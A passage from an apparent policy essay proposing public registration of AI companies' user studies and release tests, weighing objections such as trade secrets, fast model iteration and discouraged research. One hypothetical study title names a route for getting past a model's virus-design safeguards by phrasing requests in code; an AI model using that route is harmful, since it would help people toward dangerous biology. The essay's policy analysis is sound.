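The entry doesn't show whether the 400 people felt better without the chatbot. But a reporter or senator could ask, and the company could no longer imply that it had never looked. If Project Mercury had been on such a register, Meta would have found it much harder to simply answer "No" to the Senate. Stating the main measure in advance would also stop a company from leading with whichever score looked best. Registration seems to have reduced that practice in heart research.

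Medical journals refuse to publish unregistered trials, but that threat wouldn't work on AI companies, which don't need journals to sell their products. Regulators and evaluators could instead refuse to count unregistered tests as evidence that a model is safe. A company could still run a quick private pilot and register the study only if the pilot went well. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this by comparing the register with the company's internal records, if they could see enough of them.

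One good objection is that a title such as "Can users remove the safeguards on virus design by writing in code?" would tell attackers where to look. The company could file the full plan with a regulator and publish only a date and a broad subject until it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's "Slow Track" does roughly this for incidents that affect third parties.

Trade secrets are a problem for registering studies of models still in training, since an entry might reveal to competitors when to expect a new model and what it can do. The objection is much weaker for studies of people using a chatbot already on sale. Drug companies have competitors too, and registration has not stopped them from developing drugs.

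The speed of AI research is harder to deal with. A drug stays the same during a trial that may last years, while an AI company may change its model and its tests every week. Nobody could usefully register each of the test runs that Anthropic searched for break-ins. A workable register would have to cover only studies of users and the main tests a company relies on when it decides to release a model, and allow changes if they are dated. Companies would then have some reason to keep awkward work informal enough to stay off the register.

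The most serious objection is that a register could discourage research. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a new drug, but an AI company can sell a chatbot without ever measuring loneliness. If the AI company had to announce each study it started, a cautious lawyer would advise against starting any. Companies that looked for harm would then seem worse than those that didn't. A register of user studies would therefore work properly only if companies also had to do some of the studies. Meta's settlement partly does this for teenagers on its apps, but none of the AI laws described above requires a chatbot maker to count the users it harms.
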